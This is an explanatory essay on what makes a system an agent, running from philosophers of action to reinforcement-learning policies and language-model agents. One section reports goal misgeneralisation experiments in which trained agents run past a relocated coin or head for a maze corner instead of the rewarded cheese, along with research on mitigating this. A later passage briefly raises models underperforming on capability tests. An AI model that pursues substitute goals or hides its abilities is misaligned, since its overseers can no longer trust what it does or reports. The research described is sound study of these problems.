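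An animal needs effect sensing, at least in the loose version, to learn in this way from the results of its own actions, but it does not need full action-outcome knowledge. For example, a rat whose lever pressing has become a habit keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, but its pressing is still a learned response.

Dretske's condition is harder to apply to inborn behaviour. If a young spider walks without having learned to, its walking doesn't meet the condition, although Frankfurt's contrast between walking and having its legs pulled is just as clear. One could say that the spider acts, but not yet for a reason of its own. Like Wright's account of goals, the condition also depends on history, so it has the same odd result for exact copies. An exact copy of the bird would avoid the same butterflies from its first day, but by Dretske's standard it would have no reason for doing so.

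### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews attempts to extend Frankfurt's view to habitual and automatic actions, finds them problematic, and recommends the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's approach. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe characterised intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason.

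Her main example is a man who moves his arm up and down to operate a pump, which he is doing to send poisoned water to a house and kill the people in it. His movements may also startle a squirrel. If we ask why he is startling the squirrel and he sincerely replies that he wasn't aware of it, he isn't startling it intentionally. An action is therefore intentional only under the descriptions the agent has in mind.

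Anscombe held that a person acting intentionally knows what she is doing *without observation*. Someone who wants to know what another person is writing on a board has to look, but the writer can know with her eyes shut what she is writing. If a woman says "I am pressing button A" and presses button B by mistake, the mistake is in what she did, and we wouldn't normally tell her to correct her statement. In this kind of knowledge, the judgement is the standard that the action has to match.

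For action that requires self-knowledge, an agent must attribute a goal to itself without relying on observation. The program of Botelho and colleagues attributes a goal to itself only by observation, because it works out the goal from a record of its own behaviour. On Anscombe's view, observation is how we learn what other people are doing.

### Davidson's carbon copier

Davidson replied with the case of a man who writes on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. The man isn't confident that he is succeeding. Davidson argued that if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he does not know or even firmly believe that he is doing so. Some recent experiments appear to support this judgement.

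While he writes, the man cannot sense any error on the tenth sheet or tell whether pressing harder is helping. But he knows that pressing harder produces more copies, and that he is trying to make ten. He has action-outcome knowledge and self-attribution without meeting the two weaker forms of the criterion. The example counts against the claim that agents always know they are succeeding, but the man still has some idea of what he is doing.

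Defenders of Anscombe reply by distinguishing two versions of the case. Normally the man can check the sheets afterwards and make more copies if some are illegible. He can then know that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt fails, just as someone can know that she is crossing a street although she may never reach the other side. If he has only one attempt, he does not know, but then success would be partly luck, and it is doubtful that he would be making ten copies intentionally. This reply relies on feedback, since the man knows what he is doing when he has a chance to find and correct his errors.

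The philosopher John Schwenkler gives an example that is harder to answer. A man is filling one of many cisterns and knows that several are broken, but not which ones. His happens to be sound. He is fully in control and is filling it on purpose, but the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it.

Davidson accepted a weaker condition, that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. Both men meet this condition, since the copier knows that he is writing and the man at the cistern knows that he is moving his arms. But it drops the claim that made Anscombe's view interesting, that we can know events in the world, such as the filling of a cistern, as directly as we know our own minds.

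### Velleman's self-fulfilling thoughts

David Velleman tried to explain how people could know their own actions without observing them. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he proposed that people have a deep desire to know themselves. Suppose a woman thinks, "I will go to the shop, and I will go because of this very thought." If she stays at home, the thought is false and she has misunderstood herself. Her desire for self-knowledge therefore gives her a motive to go. On this account, an intention is a belief that makes itself true, and every full human action aims at self-understanding, whatever else it aims at.

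Critics reply that this looks like wishful thinking. A belief can cause its own truth without being knowledge, as when someone trips because she thinks she is about to trip. The woman could satisfy her desire just as well by dropping the belief and staying at home. Velleman answered by distinguishing thoughts that direct what we do from thoughts that merely record it, but the distinction seems to assume part of what he wanted to explain. If we already know which thoughts direct behaviour, the desire for self-knowledge explains less.

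### Infants and other animals

A baby who reaches for a rattle is surely trying to get it, but she probably has no thoughts about her reasons and no interest in understanding herself. Davidson accepted that animals do not act intentionally, because he held that intentional action requires beliefs, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and that animals lack this concept. If the same reasoning excludes infants, it is hard to explain how they develop into agents, since a baby presumably learns what her actions do by acting.

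The philosopher Helen Steward rejects Davidson's premise that agency requires acting for reasons. She cites research suggesting that children see others as agents before they attribute beliefs to them, and concludes that our ordinary idea of an agent is less demanding than Davidson's. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals can have reasons of their own without having concepts of them. If one means to an end fails, an animal can try another, so its perceptions do not simply trigger fixed responses. Psychologists looked for similar flexibility in rats, and it is better evidence of action-outcome knowledge than of self-attribution.

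Anscombe thought that animals act intentionally, but differently from people, who can also state an intention separately from carrying it out. Aristotle similarly held that animals can move voluntarily, but that only adults who can deliberate are capable of action proper. If there are several kinds of agency, the baby is not a counterexample to Velleman's theory, which can be about a kind she does not yet have.

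Butterfill supports such a distinction with an example in which a single act changes from one kind to another. Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for but not why it should console him. Then she works out the reason and carries on kissing him, now partly because she finds doing so reasonable. An observer might see no difference unless circumstances changed. If Ayesha realises that the kiss consoles Tom by showing him she is on his side, she can take his hand instead when kissing would be out of place.

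### Active inference and "strange" particles

*Active inference* is a mathematical theory in which an organism's perception and action both reduce surprise. The surprise of an observation o under a model m is −log P(o | m). With natural logarithms, an observation that the model considers 90 per cent likely has a surprise of 0.11, and one that it considers 10 per cent likely has a surprise of 2.30. Surprise is often hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses a quantity called *variational free energy*:

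F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)].

Here, s is the hidden state of the world, such as the temperature outside, and Q(s) is the system's estimate of it. The KL term measures how far this estimate is from the one that follows from the model and the observation. This term is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. A system can reduce F by improving its estimate or by changing what it observes. For example, an animal that feels too warm can conclude that the day is hot, or it can walk into the shade.

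Agency in any rich sense requires more than reducing free energy at each moment. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, compare a cooling cup of tea with a person who adds cold milk to her tea. The cup of tea cools at a rate that depends only on how much warmer it currently is than the room. It can be described as having the goal of reaching room temperature, and Beni and Friston allow it a basic kind of goal-directedness, but it has no expectations about what its actions will do. The person considers how hot her tea will be with and without the milk. Beni and Friston reserve agentic purpose for systems like her, whose models extend into the future and include the consequences of their own possible actions.

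Such systems reduce *expected* free energy, which is the expected cost of an action minus the information it is expected to provide. Suppose the tea drinker thinks that her tea is as likely to be too hot as not. Her model gives a scalded tongue a probability of 0.1 and a comfortable drink 0.9, which expresses what she wants as well as what she expects. If she drinks at once, the expected cost is

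0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 1.20.

She also finds out whether the tea was too hot, an information gain of log 2, or 0.69, so the expected free energy of drinking at once is 0.51. If milk is certain to make the tea comfortable, adding it has an expected free energy of 0.11, although she then learns nothing about how hot the tea was. She adds the milk because 0.11 is lower.

In *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things* (2023), Friston and colleagues call agents of this sort "strange" particles. A "particle" here is anything, including a person, with a boundary between its inside and its surroundings. In a strange particle, actions do not directly affect the internal states, so it must infer from its senses what it is doing. Its model treats its actions as causes of what it senses. As Beni and Friston put it, the agent "believes" that its actions will minimise expected free energy,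 and acting makes this belief true.

This resembles Velleman's idea that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief, without the special desire for self-knowledge. It requires action-outcome knowledge and a representation of what the system itself does. It is less clear whether that amounts to self-attribution, since a variable for "the action taken" need not be marked as *mine*. The requirement to look ahead excludes the bacterium that compares concentrations over the last few seconds, because its chemical memory concerns only the past. But it also excludes a thermostat along with the cooling tea, although the thermostat has a separate sensor that can be wrong and the tea does not.

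#### Whether the model is only the modeller's

The standard criticism is that the beliefs and expectations may exist only in the scientist's description. A scientist can model natural selection as a process that "expects" certain genes to do well and corrects its errors when they don't. Beni and Friston deny that this is agency because evolution does not anticipate the outcomes of its own possible actions. But the same doubt arises about animals, since a model that includes planning ahead could fit an animal's behaviour even if the animal doesn't plan ahead. Similarly, a successful prediction from the intentional stance does not show how a system works inside.

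Beni and Friston themselves warn against reading the statistical boundaries in these models literally. The models contain idealisations and distortions, so nobody can draw direct conclusions from them about how far agency extends. This weakens their claim to have found an objective measure. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman similarly ask whether the agency that biologists use to explain the behaviour of bacteria and plants is real or a useful fiction.

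A defender can point out that a strange particle must have a certain causal structure, and researchers can test for that. For example, they could change what adding milk does, tell the tea drinker, and see whether her plans change before she tastes the result. If they did, this would be evidence that she uses expectations about her actions, and the mathematics alone cannot provide such evidence.

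### Disagreements that remain

Several of these accounts conflict only if they all use the same reading of De Florio's first criterion. Burge can say that an amoeba acts without perception, and someone else can say that it perceives its distance from food, because by perception Burge means representing the world and the other person means error sensing. Frankfurt's spider guides its legs without knowing it, which does not refute Anscombe if her condition applies only to the kind of intentional action that people can put into words. Beni and Friston's criterion is also compatible with Dretske's. An animal may learn which butterflies to avoid without imagining any future, and it would then have a reason of its own but not what Beni and Friston call agentic purpose.

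Another disagreement is about which thing is acting, rather than about the readings. The pupil reflex senses and corrects an error, but we still have to decide whether the eye or the person does this, and Burge's appeal to central capacities does not settle it. Biologists can find out how closely a response depends on the animal's other needs and activities, which seems relevant, but the boundary will probably remain vague. On self-maintenance accounts, the answer would depend on what the movement contributes to keeping the whole organism going, but this would not separate walking from shivering.

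Philosophers also still disagree about whether a system's history matters. Dretske's bird and its exact duplicate have the same sensors, memories and responses, so they meet the same readings of the criteria that concern how a system works now. Calling one an agent and the other a copy of an agent makes no difference to what either will do next, and matters only if we want to know whose experience explains the behaviour.

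The dispute about self-knowledge is partly empirical. Some philosophers think that we infer what we are doing from our intentions, so quickly that we do not notice the inference. Peter Carruthers goes further, arguing that we know our own actions by the same processes we use to understand other people, only with more information. If he is right, people are more like the program that learns its goal from its own record than Anscombe supposed, and acting intentionally does not require a special kind of knowledge. Anscombe's followers reply that this would make us spectators of our own actions. That describes someone who finds herself in the kitchen and has to work out why she went there, but it seems wrong for someone in the middle of writing a sentence.

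## Trained policies: whether the system or its training does the perceiving

Unlike a thermostat's, the responses of many artificial systems are not chosen one by one by an engineer. In *reinforcement learning*, an automatic procedure lets a policy act, receives a reward that depends on the results, and adjusts the policy accordingly. The procedure registers how actions affect reward, but the finished policy may run without receiving any. It is therefore not obvious whether the policy, the training procedure or the two together meet De Florio's criteria.

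### One step of training

Suppose that a controller in a cold room can either switch on the heater or open the window. Its policy contains one adjustable number, θ, and it heats with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

Training starts with θ at 0, so p is 0.5. After each attempt, a common rule adds to θ the reward times (1 − p) if the controller heated, or the reward times −p if it opened the window. On the first attempt the controller happens to heat, the room gets warmer, and the reward is 1. This raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. Next it opens the window and the reward is −1, which raises θ to 1.12 and p to 0.75. The controller is now more likely to heat, although nobody programmed in what a heater does.

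A single update can credit the wrong cause. If the sun comes out just as the controller opens the window, the rule makes opening the window more likely. Over many attempts, however, such mistakes cancel out. Suppose that sunshine adds b to the reward whichever action the controller takes. Its average effect on θ is

p × b(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = 0.

The controller tries both actions at random, so on average the procedure separates an action's effect from what would have happened anyway. This comes close to the strict version of effect sensing, which the reversing thermostat lacked.

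Suppose that engineers stop the updates and install the controller in a house. When the room is cold, it turns on the heat three times out of four, without any reward. If an electrician crosses the wires, it still signals for heat three times out of four, but the room gets colder. If the updates had continued, the first failure would have lowered p to 0.71, and further failures would have lowered it more.

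During training, the policy and the training procedure together meet both criteria. The policy supplies the actions, and the procedure registers their results and changes the policy. The procedure alone fits the criteria less well because it never acts on the environment. After training, the policy must meet the criteria using only the information it still receives. A policy that can see a maze and a target may return to its route when pushed off it, so it can sense and correct errors much as a thermostat does. Whether it has any grasp of what its actions do depends on what it retains from training.

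One could also assess the policy together with its past training, just as Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agents lets us include the designer when assessing a thermostat. Training is more clearly part of a policy's own history than the designer's knowledge is part of the thermostat, because the policy itself tried the actions.

### Butlin on learning, functions and goals

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2022) that a system's history of learning can give it goals of its own. He starts from Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to what its internal states indicate, but objects that an image classifier meets this condition without seeming to pursue anything. For example, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity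 in it, and training made this pattern produce the label "panda".

AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the output does not affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback gives only the amount of reward, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. An action that brings no reward now may be valuable because it makes a later reward possible. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and changes in the score, had to learn moves that would improve the score only several steps later. Its training passed credit back from a reward to the moves that led to it.

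Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if

- it produces some outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning, and
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value: information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and it works to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode.

The process need not build a model of the environment. One method records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, averages the totals and favours the actions with the highest averages. It never stores which situation an action leads to, but later situations affect the totals. Butlin considers this enough, although it falls short of action-outcome knowledge.

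Butlin connects this proposal with the idea that a part of an organism has a function if natural selection preserved it because of its effects. Following Nicholas Shea, he avoids the counterexamples to Wright's broader account by considering only natural selection and learning from feedback. Training can give functions to AlexNet's internal connections, just as natural selection gave one to the heart. Goals belong to whole systems, and arise when a learning process uses the relations between actions, later situations and reward to increase the reward over an episode. Butlin does not claim that such a system has a goal in mind, or that its behaviour is goal-directed rather than habitual in the psychologists' sense.

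On this view, a policy keeps its goals when engineers freeze it, because training still explains why it acts as it does. It became an agent gradually, as learning came to explain more of its behaviour. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the policy's choices is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. The original policy chose its actions for their later effects, whereas the copy's learning process only compared its outputs with the recorded choices.

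This distinction is hard to maintain. If an engineer copies the frozen policy's weights onto another computer, the copy presumably keeps its goal, since the original training still explains what it does. But that training also explains what the mimic does, because the mimic learned from the original policy's behaviour. Butlin replies that the learning process itself must be sensitive to instrumental value, and that in the mimic's case instrumental value only played a role in producing the data. This identifies a difference between the two networks, but it's unclear why copying weights should preserve a goal if copying behaviour does not.

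Butlin's condition also excludes some systems that learn what works. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options, and its choices affect the rewards but not the situation it faces next. Butlin says systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. The controller with the heater and the window would be such a system if the room returned to the same temperature after every attempt. It would still register whether its actions helped, so Butlin's condition requires something that effect sensing does not.

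A definition based on what a system can do now gives different answers. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. By this standard, a frozen policy without such a model is not an agent, whatever its history, while a mimic that had acquired such a model could be an agent. The definition is closer to action-outcome knowledge, and applying it requires looking inside the policy.

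### Plans in a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no model of the game. It has three layers and updates its internal state three times before each move. Similar networks play better when they have extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

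Bush and colleagues guessed that the network represents, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that the network stored for one square in one layer. These probes predicted the future moves far better than probes that received the visible board, so they were not just computing the moves themselves.

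When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the network had to wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

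To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long solution. The network normally takes the short one. Along the short route, they added the pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the network's internal activity, and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the correct direction. In some puzzles the patterns concerned the player's path, and in others the path of a box. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size.

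| Layer altered | Player took longer path | With random patterns | Box took longer path | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely from pattern to pattern, and some of these patterns evidently disrupted the short solution too. Even so, the difference is large in the last layer, and the network's internal plan changed along with its moves in the examples Bush and colleagues examined. This is good evidence that the network uses the plans the probes found.

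The probes show what the network is going to do, but they don't establish that it has action-outcome knowledge, because a system could store its next moves without representing what would happen if it moved differently. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supplied part of the missing evidence by examining the connections inside a Sokoban network that had also learned without an explicit model. Some of these connections encode how each possible action changes a position, and the network uses them to extend its plans one square at a time. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can develop.

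This network therefore contains part of a model of what actions do, as Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem would lead us to expect of an agent that can pursue many goals. The model is useful in puzzles the network has never seen, and Bush and colleagues' network even adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. However, a new wall changes the layout of a puzzle, not the rules for how pushing works. If someone swapped the effects of the left and right controls, a network with frozen connections would presumably go on planning with the old effects, because it could not correct its knowledge of what actions do.

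It is also uncertain how far these findings extend. The network's internal grid matches the Sokoban board square by square, which makes local plans easy for the network to store and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

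### Running past the coin

A policy may act capably without pursuing what its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but appears to use them for a different goal.

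The reward had been correct throughout training. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and no update could favour one over the other. To tell which the agent had learned, one has to separate the coin from the end of the level, just as the devaluation tests on rats separate things that normally go together.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the *critic*, a part of the training system that estimates future reward and helps determine how the policy changes. Its estimates were high near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic and the policy had therefore learned to favour different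 things, although they had trained together on the same reward.

More varied training largely solved the problem. When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere later. In another retest, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end got a relocated coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to stay alive, not because it was looking for the coin. The trained agent continued to the right after passing the coin.

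The agent's apparent goal can also depend on the situation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided, the agent sometimes took one and sometimes the other. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by.

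Researchers found 11 channels, or sets of activity values, in the network that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Setting a single value out of 32,768 to a high number often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze. So although the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, it had a representation of the cheese's location that could guide its movement.

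*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough to teach a policy the intended goal. Suppose that reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 training mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner earns 0.99 on average, and the best policy earns 1. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best result may produce either policy. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training still produced the wrong behaviour in two kinds of maze until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from its substitute. In another kind, 1 per cent was enough.

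Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose selecting training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and what the policy earns. A policy that runs to the corner has no regret in the usual mazes but a regret of 1 in the unusual ones, so selecting for high regret makes the unusual mazes more common in training. They prove that a policy close enough to minimising the worst possible regret must also do well when the levels change. In one of their maze tasks, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1 per cent of levels were unusual. But the methods could fail if such levels were too rare to find, and in a more complex task, bad estimates of the best possible reward made one of them perform worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels.

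CoinRun shows that we cannot attribute everything training registers to the resulting policy. Training rewarded only collecting the coin, but the policy steered past enemies and pits towards the end of the level. It met the second criterion for the goal of reaching the end, which training had not rewarded in itself.

### Learning after the weights are frozen

Freezing a network's weights need not stop all learning, because a network with a memory can carry information from one step to the next in its internal activity. If it also receives its last action and the result as inputs, training can produce a policy that learns from experience while its weights stay the same.

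Suppose that engineers train such a controller in thousands of rooms, and that the heater's wires are crossed in one room out of ten. With normal wiring, a draught makes the temperature fall after one heating step in five. With crossed wires, it always falls. A good policy would start by heating. If the temperature fell after the first step, the chance that the wires were crossed would be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36,

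so it should try again. After a second fall, the chance would be 0.74, and it should reverse its output. The reversing thermostat would have switched after the first fall, and so it would have been wrong in most cases. The trained controller could do better, with no reward signal and no change to its weights, by remembering what happened after each attempt.

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues trained networks with memory on many bandit problems that differed in which options paid off. The networks could then explore a new problem and settle on a good option with their weights fixed, as long as they received the reward as an input. Such a network meets the first criterion by effect sensing while it runs, so the perceiving is not confined to training.

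What the controller can learn still depends on how varied its training is. If the wires had never been crossed in any training room, a fall in temperature would have been evidence only of a draught, and nothing in its training would have taught it to reverse.

### Agency as an indicator of consciousness

Some researchers treat capacities like these as evidence about consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators of consciousness, most of them from scientific theories. They adopted the working hypothesis that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate, but no indicator proves that a system is conscious.

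Two of the indicators nearly restate De Florio's criteria. A system has the *agency* indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it can respond flexibly when goals compete. It has the *embodiment* indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. An ordinary thermostat has neither, since it does not learn and contains no model of its effects. A system can be embodied in this sense without a physical body. Animals do something similar when they use a copy of their motor commands to predict what they will sense.

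Butlin, Long and colleagues applied these two indicators to three systems. The *virtual rodent* learned by reinforcement to control a simulated rat's body in tasks such as jumping over gaps. They counted it as an agent but were less sure that it modelled the effects of its movements. They had doubts about the agency of PaLM-E, a language model that can produce instructions for a robot, because it learned mainly by prediction and not from the results of its own actions. AdA, an agent from Google DeepMind, adapts to new tasks in a simulated world within a few attempts, without changes to its weights. They thought it was perhaps the most likely of the three to have the embodiment indicator, although it controls only a simple simulated figure. They did not consider any existing system a strong candidate for consciousness. The journal version, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*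 (2025), develops the same method.

These two indicators establish little by themselves, as the Sokoban network shows. It learned from reward and represents some effects of its actions, so it seems to have the agency indicator and at least part of the other, yet few people would conclude that it has experiences. The indicators are more informative in combination with others, but any conclusion still depends on the disputed hypothesis that computation can be enough for experience.

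#### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think that this requires *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Peter Singer argued that a stone has no interests because nothing we do to it can make it suffer. On this view, an agent that feels nothing has no interests either, however skilfully it pursues its goals. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin takes the more cautious view that sentience is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary. He starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as ones to obtain or avoid. Reinforcement learning might produce somewhat similar representations, but they would not be feelings unless they were also conscious.

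Others think agency may count independently. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats consciousness and "robust agency" as two possible routes to moral status. The argument for agency is that people care about many things besides how they feel. Someone may want a promise kept after her death, and breaking it seems to wrong her even though she will never feel anything. If frustrating a desire can be bad in itself, it might also be bad for an agent without feelings. A defender of sentience can reply that the woman's wishes matter because she was once conscious, so the example is not evidence about a being that never was.

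The agency in this argument is much richer than De Florio's criteria require. Long, Sebo and colleagues mean systems that act on something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps reflect on them. If Butlin's minimal agency were enough, every small network that had learned to find cheese would have moral status, which few people would accept. It would also be hard in practice to find out what is good for such an agent. Training rewarded the CoinRun agent for collecting coins, but a coin would do nothing for it if its goal was to reach the end of the level.

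## Language models and the agents built on them

Unlike the agents in mazes and puzzles, which learned from rewards for their actions, language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train them to do things for users. A question about what "a language model" wants may therefore be about a network that predicts text, an assistant that developers have made from it, or that assistant running in a loop with tools. These three differ considerably in what they can register about their own actions.

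### From predicting text to acting

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text is "She switched on the heater and the room got" and the actual next word is "warmer". If the model gives "warmer" a probability of 0.2, its error, or *loss*, is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise this probability. At 0.5, the loss would be 0.69.

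During training, the network's next input is what the author actually wrote, whatever the network predicted. Its outputs never change its inputs, so it gets no practice in bringing anything about. On Butlin's account, this is why it isn't yet an agent. It may still learn a lot about heaters, for example, because people write about what heaters do. This is general knowledge of which outcomes follow from which actions, whoever performs them.

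Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further, first on examples of good replies and then with reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if people or automatic checks rate them highly. The finished assistant no longer receives these ratings, but it receives the user's next message. If the user writes that the room has become colder since she followed the assistant's advice, the assistant has some information about the effects of its reply.

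An agent needs a program around the model, which engineers call a *harness*. The harness carries out the commands in the model's output, adds the results to the text and runs the model again, so each output changes the next input. For example, such an agent might have a thermometer, a window sensor and a unit that can heat or cool. It is instructed to warm a room from 15 degrees to 20, but someone has crossed the unit's wires.

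1. The agent reads the thermometer and works out that the room is 5 degrees too cold. This is error sensing.
2. It gives the command to heat, and the next reading is 13. The command and both readings are in its text, so it can register that things got worse after it acted. This is effect sensing in the loose version.
3. It checks that the window is shut, switches the unit off for a step and reads 13 again. Then it gives the command to heat once more and reads 11. It now has good evidence that its own command cools the room, which is effect sensing in the strict version.
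4. It writes down that the commands are reversed, and uses "cool" to warm the room to 20 degrees. If the user then asks for 12 degrees, it can choose the right command at once. This shows action-outcome knowledge, and the adjustment meets the second criterion.
5. It reports, "I cooled the room by mistake at first." This looks like self-attribution, but people write such sentences all the time, so a good predictor of text could produce one without representing itself.

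The weights stay the same throughout, so the agent learns only through the growing text. Effect sensing here is a capacity of the model and the harness together. If the harness passed on only the latest reading, the model could still detect that the room was too cold, but not that the temperature had fallen after its own command.

| What each could meet | Text predictor | Assistant in a conversation | Agent in a loop |
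|---|---|---|---|
| Error sensing | Only if the text describes a goal and how far off it is | If the user reports it | Yes, with a suitable tool |
| Effect sensing | No, during training | If the user reports it | Yes, if the harness keeps earlier actions and results |
| Action-outcome knowledge | General facts about actions | General facts that it can use in advice | Yes, and it can correct them from experience |
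| Self-attribution | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Adjusting to reach the goal | No, during training | Within the conversation | Yes |

### How fully models use their abilities

That an agent could do all this does not mean that it will. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far models use the abilities they have towards the goal in their instructions. Their score is

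GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to average 18 but averages only 17, it scores 2/3, because it gains two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random choice. A model that can average only 16, and does so, scores 1. Even Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, grant that this method could in theory separate the lack of a goal from the lack of an ability.

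The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. One measurement of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and the average of 25 measurements by only 0.2 centimetres. To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then simulated how well it would choose blocks if it made errors of the same size in the tower task.

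Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested in the spring of 2025, all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but still seemed to fall a little short in tasks that required measuring. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

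Another task disrupted the agent's actions. The model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, but one command in five turned into a random one, and one update in five included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. None of the models did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well here as when building was their only task. These two models could apparently correct course when a command had the wrong effect, and their weakness was gathering information beforehand.

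The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the short tasks that measure their abilities. If they underperform on those tasks too, the score is too high. The method also considers only the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. All eight models are now old, so their scores are little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

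#### Looking inside an agent in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined such tests with an analysis of the model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid to a goal square. It received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Its moves were less often optimal in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

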